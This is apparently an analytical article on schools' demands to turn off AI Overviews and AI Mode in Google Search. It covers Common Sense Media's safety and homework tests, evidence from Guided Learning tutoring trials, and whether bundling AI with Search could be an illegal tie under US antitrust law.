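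Google could say instead that generative AI has no clear boundary. When a pupil who is learning English asks Google to translate a page, the software writes new sentences. A strict ban on generative AI might cover that, although New York makes exceptions for such pupils. Google could reasonably ask districts to specify what they want removed. Most could answer quickly, because AI Overviews and AI Mode are named features that a pupil can point to on the screen. An uncertain case such as translation should have its own setting, but it hardly justifies refusing one for the clear cases.

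A better reply is that offering a filter is different from supporting a product for schools. Google might be able to hide AI Overviews tomorrow and still be unwilling to promise schools that they will stay hidden. Once it provides a setting to thousands of districts, it has to make the setting work on every device and in every language, check it each time the results page changes, and respond when a summary gets through to a class of eight-year-olds. Neither the Web filter nor the software in Los Angeles comes with such a promise. The expense is a serious objection, and people who say that Google need only add a button tend to overlook it. TechRadar came close to that view when it remarked that a switch to show or hide AI Overviews shouldn't be so difficult.

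But Google has accepted the same kind of work for Guided Learning, which is more complicated than a page of links. It also has long experience of managing settings for schools. Without an official setting, Los Angeles, Fairfax County and any district that copies them have to do the work separately, with less knowledge of Google's pages than Google has. If expense is the real obstacle, Google could say so and give schools a rough figure, but it hasn't.

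Google's strongest reply is based on where Search is heading. Google built its redesigned search box for longer questions, so a pupil might now type, "Explain why the South left the Union when Lincoln had promised not to abolish slavery where it already existed." An AI Overview can deal with this in a paragraph. A list of links may deal with it badly because few pages address exactly that point, and a pupil using links would do better with a shorter query and some patience. Google could fairly argue that plain links no longer suit the product it is building, and that a school version without AI would get worse each year as its engineers worked on other things.

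If so, a links-only version would be possible, but its drawbacks would grow over time. Teachers who ask for links might gladly accept those drawbacks, since they want pupils to learn to shorten a long question and to read more than one page. Google's own design choices would also have created much of the difficulty. Even so, a district that wants plain links from Google has a reason to press for them soon, because each redesign built around AI answers makes Phillips's claim a little more accurate.

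## Guided Learning and the problem of homework answers

With Guided Learning, Google is offering schools a tutor rather than a page of plain links. If the tutor works, schools that wanted the AI turned off because pupils used it to cheat would have less reason to object.

### Common Sense Media's tests of Search

The clearest evidence of the homework problem comes from Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* of Google Search, dated 14 July 2026. The group's researchers ran more than 2,600 searches and checked more than 2,100 of the sources that Google's AI cited. They used one account for an 11-year-old, with a parent controlling the settings, and one for a 15-year-old without parental supervision. Both accounts had Google's explicit-content filter switched on. The researchers found no meaningful difference in how Search treated the two accounts.

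In the homework test, testers gave AI Mode 180 assignments, half of them maths problem sets and half humanities essay questions. AI Mode completed every one in a form a pupil could hand in. In one case it put all the answers to a problem set in a table and offered to write out the working. Klein (2026), in *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search's AI Tools Are Bad for Kids*, quotes Torney as saying that the chatbot was "very happy to do our homework for us". Torney had sometimes met more resistance from Google's other Gemini apps.

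Google opens AI Mode automatically when someone attaches a photo or a file to a search. A pupil can therefore get this kind of help by searching with a photo of the worksheet, without having to look for AI Mode.

The researchers also tested for five kinds of severe harm: suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation and faked images, dangerous substances, beliefs that reflect an impaired sense of reality, and disordered eating. Search failed in all five. The group wanted a crisis line or a medical referral in at least 95% of the cases that clearly called for one, and neither feature came close overall. An AI Overview replied "grindset locked in!" to a tester who boasted of going three days without sleep, which can be a sign of mania.

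| What Common Sense Media measured | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Homework assignments completed | No figure given | 180 of 180 |
| Crisis line or medical referral when a prompt called for one | 58% | 77% |
| The same, for prompts about eating disorders | 38% | 65% |
| Questions with a false premise that the AI corrected | About 50% | About 80% |
| Correct answers to factual questions with known answers | 85–90% | 90–100% |

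AI Mode was the feature that did the homework, but it did better than AI Overviews on every measure in the table that covered both. It did worse on a test of social bias, scoring 1.45 out of 5 against 2.02 for AI Overviews. On suicidal thoughts, AI Mode gave a crisis line or a referral in 96% of cases, just above the group's minimum, so the failure in that category came from AI Overviews.

Common Sense Media gave the two features together its lowest rating, "unacceptable risk". Under the group's rules, a severe harm that occurs often enough leads to the lowest rating no matter how well the product does otherwise. Search would therefore have received that rating even if AI Mode had refused all 180 assignments.

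The tests have some limits. The researchers used family accounts, so the results describe a child at home more directly than a pupil on a managed student account. They ran every search from the San Francisco Bay Area. They also chose the prompts, so the percentages don't measure how often a child meets a bad answer in an ordinary week. The institute gets some of its money from companies whose products it reviews, although it says that it alone controls its findings. The assessment dates the testing from 19 May to 1 July, but Klein says it ended on 1 June. The later date is more likely, because one of the errors she describes concerns the music chart of 20 June.

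### Google's reply to the tests

Google told Klein that it could not replicate many of the results and that its own testing had produced better answers. A spokesman, Davis Thomson, called the prompts a "narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" that did not reflect how people use Search. He also pointed out that parents could turn Search off.

Google and its critics could both be honestly describing what they saw, because the AI can answer the same question differently each time. When the researchers repeated identical history questions, 43% of the answers differed in ways that mattered, such as accuracy or depth. Google had also seen a draft of the assessment before publication and said it had made changes to deal with some of the prompts, so anyone who tried those prompts afterwards might well have got better answers. Common Sense Media did not check the changes before it published.

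This does little to weaken the homework result. If AI Mode refused one assignment in fifty, the chance of seeing no refusals in 180 would be under 3%. The test is also realistic, since a pupil might well upload a set of maths problems to get the answers.

Google's objection is stronger for the mental health prompts. "I don't see the point in doing anything anymore" could come from a child in danger or from a bored one, and Google told Klein that wrongly assuming a crisis could itself do harm. Common Sense Media replies that offering a crisis line to someone who doesn't need it is harmless, while missing someone who does can be fatal. The research it cites is about asking people whether they have had suicidal thoughts, which isn't quite the same as offering a crisis line. But many of the prompts were much clearer, and AI Overviews missed 29% of even the explicit statements about suicide.

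Reich, the MIT researcher who had criticised the August rollout, disagreed with Google's view of the tests. He told PBS News that it was "deeply disturbing how poorly these widely accessible tools do" (*Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds*).

### Why chatbots do the work by default

Kevin McKee, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, acknowledged the homework problem to Meltzer. He said that Google trains its models by default to be "helpful assistants that can do the work for the user", but that in education "students need to do the work themselves in order to learn".

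An office worker who asks a chatbot to summarise a long document usually just wants the summary. But a teacher sets an essay on the Civil War so that pupils practise writing one, and a chatbot that writes it when a pupil asks defeats that purpose. Better models make the problem worse because their essays are more convincing.

An assistant that gives pupils the answer takes away the productive struggle, including the failed attempts they may make before solving a problem. Common Sense Media says that this effort helps develop a child's reasoning, working memory and confidence, and that a polished answer that arrives in seconds cuts it short.

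A pupil can also struggle without learning anything. Google's *AI in education* distinguishes productive struggle from "maximal struggle". A pupil who cannot start a physics problem because of one unfamiliar word gains little from staring at it for twenty minutes. A good tutor explains the word and leaves the physics to the pupil. Guided Learning therefore has to do more than refuse to give answers. It has to work out which part of the task the teacher set as practice and which parts merely get in the way, usually with no prior information about the pupil or the teacher.

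### How Guided Learning should handle a homework request

In Search, the process begins when Google's software detects that a pupil wants homework help. Google's two examples, a pasted physics problem and a book report, are fairly easy to spot because physics problems tend to contain quantities, units and a final question, and hardly anyone outside a school writes book reports.

Guided Learning gives the pupil a question or a first step where an AI Overview would give a summary. It then uses the pupil's reply to choose what comes next. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2026) describes the version in the Gemini app as a mixture of guided questions, feedback that adapts to the pupil, and "step-by-step scaffolding". Teachers use "scaffolding" to mean temporary help, such as a hint, that a pupil should soon be able to do without.

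Suppose a pupil has to work out how long a stone takes to fall from a bridge into a river 20 metres below, ignoring air resistance, and pastes in the problem. The exchange that follows is invented, and Google's software might handle the problem differently.

An AI Overview would probably state the formula, put in the numbers and give the answer, about 2 seconds. Guided Learning might first ask how fast the stone is moving when it begins to fall. The pupil answers zero. Guided Learning then asks what happens to the speed after that, and the pupil remembers that it rises by 9.8 metres per second every second. The pupil then tries a half-remembered formula, distance equals acceleration times time squared, and gets 1.4 seconds.

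That is wrong, because the formula should include a factor of one half. Guided Learning could say so, but it might instead ask how fast the stone would be going after 1.4 seconds. The pupil works out about 14 metres per second. Guided Learning then asks for the stone's average speed on the way down, which is half of that, or 7 metres per second. At that speed, the stone would have fallen only about 10 metres in 1.4 seconds. The bridge is 20 metres high, so the pupil goes back to the formula, finds the missing half and gets 2 seconds. Guided Learning might finish by asking about a bridge four times as high. The fall would take twice as long, and the pupil would need to understand the formula to see why.

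The AI Overview is quicker and contains no mistakes, but it gives the pupil no chance to make the mistake about the missing half, which a teacher would want to find before the exam.

A book report is harder to guide, because it has no single answer to withhold. The software might prompt the pupil to pick the character who changes most and find a scene that shows the change, then suggest an order for the paragraphs. If the pupil keeps asking for suggestions, Guided Learning will eventually have more or less written the report.

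### The rollout and the way out of Guided Learning

Google introduced Guided Learning in the Gemini chatbot in August 2025. On 3 November 2026 it began adding the feature to Google Classroom worldwide, in schools that had already enabled Gemini. According to Rojas, a pilot in Search was to follow later that month at selected American schools, before any expansion. It is unclear whether the pilot began on time.

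In January, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) of Gemini K-12, the version of the chatbot for schools, had already reported serious weaknesses in Guided Learning. The reviewers liked the idea of teaching through questions and thought it could help pupils who used it properly. But Guided Learning wrote essays and completed uploaded worksheets when they asked it to, and it also chatted about collecting Pokémon cards.

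Pupils could leave Guided Learning even more easily, by switching back to the ordinary chatbot at any time. The reviewers concluded that the feature worked only for pupils who already wanted to learn that way. A tired pupil with an essay due the next morning is unlikely to want that.

Google has since tried to stop pupils from leaving Guided Learning during lessons. In June, Mennuti (2026) announced in *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead* that teachers would be able to lock pupils' screens to it. The lock requires one of Google's paid packages for schools and a Chromebook for the teacher and every pupil. It works only during class time, so it cannot help with homework.

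The November announcement may go further. Meltzer reports that Gemini will run in Guided Learning mode when a school turns it on. This deals with the reviewers' main complaint if pupils cannot switch out of that mode. If Guided Learning is only the default, a pupil can still get an essay with one more click.

Meanwhile, Google has been making it easier to get finished work from the public version of Search. In August, *5 new ways to level up your learning with Search* (Verma, 2026) described a feature that would use a photo of a pupil's work to point out mistakes and coach the pupil through the next step. The post also announced that AI Mode could turn uploaded notes and slides into ready-made documents and presentations. A pupil could use the documents for revision, as Google suggests, or hand one in.

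### The evidence that it teaches

The main evidence that Guided Learning improves learning comes from Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial that the company ran with a partner, Fab AI, in 12 secondary schools between October and December 2025. It enrolled 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 maths classes. Within each school and year group, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly maths lessons. Their pupils were meant to use it for about 12 hours each over eight weeks. The other classes had their usual lessons.

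Teachers in both groups had the same one-day training. In the Guided Learning lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the maths tests and calculated the scores without knowing which pupils had used the AI.

Pupils in the Guided Learning classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of this size would lift a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The figure includes pupils in those classes who used the tool very little. Google estimates a gain of 0.380 for pupils who completed the 12 hours.

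The result is encouraging but imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true benefit could be close to nothing or almost twice the estimate. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, lists 1,423 pupils in the final balanced sample, about a fifth fewer than enrolled.

Google DeepMind (2026) equated the eight-week gain with "roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning progress". This estimate is based on typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, and it implies that pupils there usually gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a year. The same gain represents less time where pupils normally learn more in a year, so Guided Learning is unlikely to give American pupils an extra year of maths progress in one term.

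Stronger pupils benefited more. The benefit grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation a pupil started above the average. If this pattern held evenly, a pupil who started one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and one who started one below would gain about 0.06. Google acknowledges the problem and notes that new classroom technology often widens such gaps. It suspects that reading ability, motivation and familiarity with computers all play a part. A tutor that works through written questions may be least useful to weaker pupils, who most need the help.

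Pupils in the trial were mainly after direct answers in only 5% of conversations, and only 2.1% of Gemini's messages gave a solution directly. Guided Learning wrote whole essays in the January tests, but those testers were trying to get finished work out of it. The pupils in Sierra Leone were sitting next to a classmate in a lesson their teacher had planned, and had much less reason to try. The trial shows what Guided Learning can do for pupils who cooperate with it, and Google gives the teachers much of the credit.

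Google has supported or reported at least two other trials of AI tutoring. In summer 2025, Eedi, a company that makes learning software, ran one with Google DeepMind in five British secondary school classrooms. LearnLM, a family of Google models built for teaching, provided the tutoring, and expert human tutors supervised it. Eedi reports that this combination did better than human tutors alone, but a pupil using Guided Learning on a school Chromebook will not have an expert tutor checking what the AI writes.

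The other trial involved more than 300 students at the University of Tokyo, who spent half a day studying statistics. Rojas reports that students with standard online resources improved their scores by 5.3 percentage points, and those who also had Guided Learning improved by 8.1 points. The results are preliminary, and Google had not published the full report when it described them to journalists. This comparison is closer to what schools need to know about Search, because both groups had online material. But results from students at a leading Japanese university are a poor guide to how twelve-year-olds will behave.

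| Trial | Learners | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, Google and Fab AI | 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes | Guided Learning in half of maths lessons, or usual lessons | 0.258 standard deviations in favour of Guided Learning |
| Britain, Eedi and Google DeepMind | Five secondary school classrooms | LearnLM with human supervision, or human tutors alone | LearnLM with supervision did better |
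| University of Tokyo, reported by Google | More than 300 university students | Online resources with Guided Learning, or without it | Gains of 8.1 and 5.3 percentage points |

None of these trials tested Guided Learning in Search or took place in an American school. They also don't show whether Guided Learning is better for pupils than an ordinary chatbot, or whether it reduces copying. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) came closer to the right design. It assigned 572 students at the University of Nottingham to learn some Esperanto with web browsing only, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT and brief advice on using it to learn. Google's pilot in Search would be a good opportunity to run a similar trial in schools, which could give some classes plain links, some AI Overviews and some Guided Learning, and then test every pupil without a computer.

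### Whether a tutor removes the reason to turn AI off

Phillips offers schools "not comfortable" with Google's changes the option of going without Search. This treats a school that refuses the AI as one that has turned down a teaching aid. The implied argument is that schools want AI off because it does pupils' homework, and that they will have no good reason to want it off once it stops doing so.

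Guided Learning may not stop Search from completing pupils' homework. In the tests of Search, AI Mode completed the homework, but Meltzer describes Guided Learning as a replacement for AI Overviews. Google's example of a pasted physics problem suggests that typed questions will get guidance, but in the system tested in the summer, a pupil who photographed the same problem would go straight to AI Mode. Unless Google also puts Guided Learning in AI Mode or removes AI Mode from school accounts, pupils will still have the easiest way to get homework answers.

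Google's software will also make errors in recognising homework. In a hypothetical school, pupils make 1,000 searches in a day, and 100 of them are requests for homework answers. If the software recognises 90 of these, it misses ten. If it also mistakes 5% of the other 900 searches for homework, 45 searches for a quick fact will produce a lesson instead. Google could set the software to treat more searches as homework, but then more pupils would have to answer questions about gravity before they could check a formula. Teachers would hear about those cases before the missed ones, since pupils rarely complain about being given an answer.

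Pupils will also learn how to avoid the questions. The pupil who pasted in the bridge problem could instead ask, "How long does an object take to fall 20 metres?" This is the same problem without the bridge, and a curious adult might type the same words. For the book report, a pupil could ask separately about the plot, the themes and the main character, then combine the answers. Each is a reasonable question for someone studying the book. Google might do better if it also looked at the pupil's earlier searches or the assignment in Classroom, but that would mean using more information about children to decide what they may see.

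Google could fairly reply that plain links don't prevent copying either. Pupils were finding plot summaries and ready-made book reports online long before AI Overviews. With a links-only page, they would have to click on a site and choose a passage, which is only slightly more work, and nothing on the page would encourage them to think. Guided Learning might hinder a pupil determined to copy more than plain links would.

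Personal phones weaken the case for both Guided Learning and a ban, because pupils can still have AI Mode do the whole worksheet on their own accounts. PBS News cites a Common Sense Media survey in which three quarters of American children aged 9 to 17 used AI summaries in search results. A tutor or a block on the school laptop matters more in class, where a teacher can see which device a pupil is using, and for pupils who have only the school's laptop.

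Even a perfect tutor would not address several of the schools' other worries. The severe-harm tests covered situations unrelated to homework, such as a child telling Search about going days without sleep. If Google removes AI Overviews from school accounts, pupils may be safer, since AI Overviews did worse than AI Mode in those tests. But that benefit would come from taking AI away, and a page of plain links would provide it too. Teaching through questions also doesn't protect pupils from a tutor that gets its facts wrong, because pupils who know little about a subject will find it hard to notice the errors.

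People also disagree about which part of the work counts as productive struggle. The bridge problem is meant to teach physics, so searching for the formula is a small chore, but a history lesson may be meant to teach pupils to find sources and decide which to trust. A pupil can get excellent questions from Guided Learning about why the South seceded and still have only one source, Gemini. A product designer may see comparing four websites as unproductive struggle, while many history teachers would say it is the reason they set the assignment.

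Common Sense Media's July assessment advised Google to direct pupils who ask for finished homework towards "learning support", which is close to what Google announced in November. As a separate recommendation in the same list, it asked Google to give schools separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode and to keep both features off by default on school accounts. Google has adopted the first recommendation and, in Phillips's remarks, offers it to schools that had asked for the second.

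Guided Learning answers the objection of a school that accepts pupils using AI but wants it to stop giving them answers. A high school physics teacher with the lock switched on and time to plan the lesson could reasonably want it, and the Sierra Leone trial gives some grounds for optimism. It is much less useful to a school that wants young children to have no generative AI. Such a school may even welcome the option to have no Search for that age group. Klein reports that Common Sense Media was already advising elementary schools in July to keep pupils off Google Search and have them use databases checked by a librarian. A middle school is in the hardest position if its pupils are old enough to research on the open web but, in the school's view, too young for a chatbot.

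## One product or two: the antitrust question

A middle school that wants plain links for its pupils can get Google Search only with generative AI attached. American antitrust law calls it tying when a seller supplies one product only on condition that the buyer also takes a second, separate product, and some tying is illegal. Here, Search would be the tying product, which the buyer wants, and the AI would be the tied product, which comes attached to it.

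A plaintiff in a tying case generally has to show that there are two products and that the seller will not supply the first without the second. The seller must also have enough power in the market for the first product to force the second on buyers, and the arrangement must affect a substantial amount of trade in the second. If Search and its AI are a single product, the case fails on the first requirement, as it would against a shop that sells shoes only in pairs.

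When Phillips says that Search and AI are "deeply integrated", he is describing how Google built Search. Judges mostly mean something else when they call a product integrated.

### Surgery and anaesthetics

The leading test comes from a dispute at a hospital near New Orleans. In 1977 Edwin Hyde, an anaesthetist, applied to join the staff of East Jefferson Hospital. The hospital turned him down because it had promised all its anaesthetic work to one firm, Roux & Associates. Patients having operations there had to use a Roux anaesthetist, and Hyde argued that this was illegal.

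In *Jefferson Parish Hospital District No. 2 v. Hyde* (1984), the hospital argued that it was selling a "functionally integrated package of services", much as Google might say of Search. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that defence, holding that the number of products depends "on the character of the demand for the two items", whatever the functional link between them. There are two products if enough people want to buy the second one separately to make selling it that way efficient.

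The Court treated surgery and anaesthesia as two products, even though surgery is hardly possible without an anaesthetic. Patients and surgeons often asked for a particular anaesthetist, the hospital billed for anaesthesia separately, and other hospitals let patients choose. The Court also listed older cases in which it had condemned ties between products when one was useless without the other, such as salt machines and salt, or tabulating machines and punch cards.

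Two different items can also count as one product. The justices recalled a 1953 case about a New Orleans publisher that sold advertising in its morning and evening newspapers only as a package. Readers could easily tell the papers apart, but advertisers wanted to reach readers and did not care which paper they read, so the Court treated the advertising space as one product.

Engineering integration and legal integration are separate questions. A court could find two products even if Google proved that Search could not run without Gemini, or one product even if Google admitted that it could quickly remove AI Overviews.

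Hyde lost his case anyway, because East Jefferson lacked the power to force an anaesthetist on patients. About 70% of the patients in the parish went to other hospitals.

### Windows and Internet Explorer

The closest precedent in software is the government's case against Microsoft. In the 1990s Microsoft built its web browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows and gave users no proper way to remove it. The government accused Microsoft of trying to crush Netscape, a smaller company whose popular browser threatened to make Windows less important.

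In 1998, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, took a generous view of such combinations. According to the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, the court ruled that a combination was not a tie if it offered benefits customers could not get by buying the two parts separately. AI Overviews might pass this test, since they draw on Google's own index and ranking.

The D.C. Circuit returned to the subject in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001). Microsoft did not dispute that many people wanted other browsers. It argued that its rivals let customers remove the browser only because none had integrated one as deeply as Microsoft had. Phillips gives schools a very similar explanation.

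The D.C. Circuit thought the Supreme Court's test worked badly for new combinations because it looks backward. Before a company builds a feature into a product, anyone who wants the feature has to get it separately. A court that looks at demand from that time will find two products, even if customers later prefer the combination. The lower court had treated Microsoft's tie as illegal "per se", meaning without weighing its benefits. The D.C. Circuit threw out that finding and required a comparison of harms and benefits, known as the rule of reason. The government dropped the tying claim a few months later, so no court made that comparison.

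Judges in Washington would probably start from this ruling in a case about Search, but it may not apply directly. The D.C. Circuit limited it to "platform software", such as Windows, on which other companies' programs run. Search is not obviously software of that kind.

Microsoft still lost on a related point that may matter more to schools. It had left Internet Explorer off the Windows menu for removing programs. The court held that this unlawfully helped protect the Windows monopoly, because it discouraged computer makers from installing a second browser and Microsoft gave no good reason for it. A dominant company can therefore break the law by giving customers no way to remove or turn off a product, even if nobody proves a tie. But the court condemned the omission because it hurt Netscape and other rivals, and customer annoyance alone would not have been enough.

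Both courts also treated what other sellers do as a clue to what customers want. Bing and DuckDuckGo, like Google, put AI-written answers on their results pages, which suggests that many users like the combination. But DuckDuckGo lets users turn the answers off, so some may want search without them.

### The lawsuits over AI Overviews

Publishers have already asked a court to treat AI Overviews as a separate product. Chegg, which sells homework help online, sued Google in February 2025. It complained that Google had scraped its material and used it to answer questions on the results page, destroying demand for Chegg's own service (Fortune, 2025). Penske Media, the owner of Rolling Stone and Variety, sued later that year. It objected that a website could not appear in Google's ordinary results without also supplying material for its AI answers (Slashdot, *Judge Dismisses Chegg and Penske Antitrust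 Lawsuits Targeting Google AI Search*, 2026).

Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington dismissed both suits on 30 September 2026. The publishers had argued that Google engaged in reciprocal dealing, in which two parties agree to buy from each other, with publishers supplying articles and Google supplying visitors. Mehta answered that the publishers merely hoped for visitors and that "an expectation is not an agreement" (quoted in Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*).

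The tying claims failed for other reasons. *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* (Singh, 2026) gives the fullest account of the claims and compares them with an earlier suit by two newspaper companies, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers. Mehta had dismissed that suit in March. The table also includes the claim a school might make.

| Who claimed a tie | Tying product | Tied product | What Mehta decided |
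|---|---|---|---|
| Chegg and Penske | Visitors from Google Search | Use of publishers' content for AI | Google promises publishers no particular amount of traffic, so it set no such condition |
| Penske | Google Search | AI Overviews | Penske had not plausibly alleged two separate products |
| Helena and Emmerich | Visitors from Google Search | Supply of publishers' content | Google was acquiring the content, so this was not an ordinary tie |
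| A school (hypothetical) | Google Search | AI Overviews and AI Mode | He has not considered such a claim |

Penske's claim about AI Overviews is the closest to what schools are saying. Singh writes that Mehta "viewed search and its AI features as one integrated product". Mehta had reached much the same result in March, when he held that the newspaper companies had not established that either AI Overviews or the Gemini chatbot was separate from Search (Mealey's, *Judge Dismisses Publishers' AI Antitrust Tying Claims Against Google*, 2026).

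Tobitt (2026), in *US judge dismisses Google monopoly claim brought by local publishers*, reports that the judge considered Gemini a better candidate for a separate product than Google's summaries of search results, although he still found the claim implausible. That ranking makes sense if the question is what people want to buy, since many people choose between Gemini and ChatGPT, but hardly anyone looks for another company to summarise Google's results.

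Mehta made these rulings before any trial. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. No engineer had testified about how Google puts a results page together. Mehta therefore did not find that AI Overviews are technically inseparable from Search, and he did not need to under the Supreme Court's test.

Mehta rejected the particular theories the publishers had advanced, according to Singh. Some reports made the ruling sound broader, including Bryant's, which said that, according to the judge, antitrust law does not apply to AI Overviews of news stories. A Japanese trade report, 久遠 (2026), *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*, adds that a claim of attempted monopolisation failed because the publishers had defined the market too vaguely, and that Mehta did not decide the state-law claims. In the March ruling,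 Mehta also held that the newspaper companies had sued too late and were not participants in the market they said Google had restrained, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats News Publishers’ ‘Monopoly Broth’ Antitrust Claims* (2026) reported.

Penske Media (2026) argued in a brief against dismissal that it had plausibly alleged both separate products and coercion. In May, Chegg and Penske asked for a hearing and insisted that their claims differed from Helena's "in outcome-determinative ways", according to MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media seek oral argument on Google's motions to dismiss* (2026).

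It is unclear whether either company has appealed or filed an amended complaint since September, and neither step seems to have been reported by early December. An appeal is usually due within 30 days of final judgment, so the deadline may have passed, but reporters can easily miss a notice of appeal because it is a short document.

### What a school could argue that Penske could not

Singh thinks the publishers drew the line between products in the wrong place. She argues that Google acquires their articles both to index them for Search and to train and inform its AI. A publisher can block another AI company's crawler, the program that collects web pages, without losing its place in Google's results, but it can't do the same with Google, which she says uses the same crawlers for both purposes. She wants the government to sue Google for abusing its power as a buyer of content.

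Schools can't use her argument directly because they don't sell articles to Google. But it shows that the number of products can depend on whose dealings with Google a court examines. In Hyde's case, the Supreme Court looked at what the hospital sold to patients and set aside its contract with Roux. A court hearing a school's claim would have to look at what schools want from Google, which Mehta had no reason to do in a case about publishers.

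A district would have some evidence of demand for Search without AI. Administrators can point to their own requests for it. Software companies are also competing to sell them tools that remove AI Overviews, which suggests that those companies expect customers.

This evidence only partly fits the test in Hyde's case, where the Court asked whether people wanted to choose their anaesthetist separately, not whether they wanted surgery without one. A district that wants Google's links and another company's AI tutor fits that test well. Los Angeles fits it less well because it wants the links and no AI from anyone, although it clearly regards Search and AI Overviews as different things.

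### Pizzo's theory about the missing switch

Tracy Pizzo believes the publishers' cases may explain why Google won't give schools an off switch. She worked at Google for more than a decade, largely on education and ethical standards for AI, and left in 2022. She told NPR that the judge had decided Search and AI "are an integrated product", and that giving schools a switch would be "evidence that they can be separated", which would undermine Google's victory.

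This is a conjecture about Google's motive. Pizzo left four years before the announcement and offers no inside account of how the company made its decision.

Her theory depends on what Mehta decided, and he did not decide that Google is unable to separate Search and AI. Google won even though it had offered the public a Web filter without AI Overviews since May 2024. A switch for schools would be further proof that Google can separate them, which was already fairly clear, and it would not contradict the ruling.

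The switch would also come too late to affect the existing cases directly. An appeals court reviewing this kind of dismissal considers the complaint the judge had before him, and would not normally consider a setting that Google introduced afterwards. A new plaintiff could mention the switch in its complaint, and so could Chegg or Penske if the court let them amend theirs.

If such a case reached trial, the judge would probably admit the evidence, because federal courts set a low bar for relevance. Google might cite a rule that stops plaintiffs from using a company's later improvements to prove earlier wrongdoing, but the rule has an exception for cases in which the company disputes that the improvement was feasible. Google could exclude evidence of the switch more easily by conceding that separation had always been possible, but that would contradict its claim that Search and AI cannot be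 separated.

Admissible evidence can still be weak. Google could say that it had adapted one product for children, and that leaving out a feature for some users does not make that feature a separate product. A jury might well accept that argument.

Pizzo's theory is more plausible if the worry is about demand. If Google offered the switch and 5,000 districts used it, Google would have a precise record of how many customers prefer Search without AI, which is much closer to what courts consider under the Supreme Court's test. A cautious company lawyer might reasonably want to avoid creating that record. But Google's refusal has also led districts, parents and hundreds of its own employees to put the same demand in writing.

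The timing gives the theory only limited support. Google made its announcement less than five weeks after Mehta's ruling in its favor. But it had offered no permanent way to turn off AI Overviews since launching them in 2024, nine months before Chegg sued. Concern for a 2026 ruling cannot explain that earlier choice, though it might explain why Google did not relent when schools complained.

Guided Learning is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because a company trying to hide that Search works without AI Overviews would be unlikely to announce a replacement for them in a blog post. Google might reply that Search would still contain some form of generative AI, so it could still describe Search and AI as integrated.

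NPR put Pizzo's idea to antitrust experts, who "weren't entirely convinced, but also didn't dismiss it altogether". It did not name or quote them, so readers cannot tell which part they doubted. Google referred NPR to its original announcement and did not respond to further questions about a connection with the antitrust cases. Companies seldom discuss legal strategy with reporters, so its silence is little evidence either way. Pizzo may be right that the lawsuits made Google more reluctant. But the expense of a links-only version, or a wish to get pupils used to its AI, would explain the policy just as well.

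### Khan's charge and the search monopoly case

Lina Khan is a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. On the day of the announcement, she wrote that "Google is using its search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI", as Ortutay reported. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, also accused Google of using monopoly power.

Khan's claim that Google has a monopoly is well supported. The federal government and a group of states took Google to trial in September 2023. After a nine-week trial, Judge Mehta concluded in August 2024 that "Google is a monopolist", according to the Department of Justice (2025). Mehta later dismissed the publishers' suits. Singh puts Google's share of general search queries at 89.2%. East Jefferson Hospital, by comparison, had about 30% of local patients.

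In *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recalled that Google had maintained its monopolies through exclusive distribution agreements, under which companies such as phone makers and browser developers made Google the default search engine on their products. He did not find that Google had broken the law by being large or by adding AI to Search. AI Overviews did not reach the American public until after the trial, and the case was not about schools.

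The remedies don't help schools much either. In September 2025 Mehta restricted exclusive deals, including those for Gemini, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. The remedies last six years, and a technical committee helps enforce them, according to Fortune (2025). Mehta took seriously the risk that Google would carry its dominance in search into generative AI, but he addressed it mainly through Google's distribution contracts and did not require a version of Search without AI.

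Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and the states appealed the remedies in February. Chrome's future was still in dispute in August, when an advocacy group argued that Google should have to give it up. The 2024 finding stands unless a higher court overturns it, so Khan was entitled to rely on it in November.

Her claim of coercion is harder to assess. The Supreme Court defines "forcing" as using market power to make a buyer do something it would not do in a competitive market. Google's share of search suggests that it has such power in general, but its power over a particular school district depends on how easily the district can leave. Google's lawyers could cite Jack Kelanic's claim that Los Angeles could switch search engines overnight as evidence that nobody had forced the district to do anything.

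The justices in Hyde's case also used the example of a grocer. A grocer who stocks four brands of cookies doesn't have to stock a fifth because a customer wants it. But if he makes customers take cookies they don't want before he will sell them food they need and can't readily get elsewhere, there may be a tie. Google could argue that it is like the grocer who won't stock a fifth brand, since it has chosen not to offer links-only Search. Khan's accusation fits the second example, because it is that Google makes people who want Search take AI too.

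She also wrote that Google would "punish those who don't fall in line". Even if she could prove that, it would not settle whether the arrangement is an illegal tie. The Supreme Court wrote that the hospital could have chosen Roux because he was the best doctor available or because he was the administrator's son-in-law. Either way, the Court asked whether the hospital had used market power to force Roux on patients.

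### A free service and the missing rival

Schools don't pay Google for Search or for the AI in it, and the Supreme Court described tying in terms of purchases. The Clayton Act, which deals specifically with tying, covers only goods, so a school would have to rely on the broader Sherman Act, as Hyde did.

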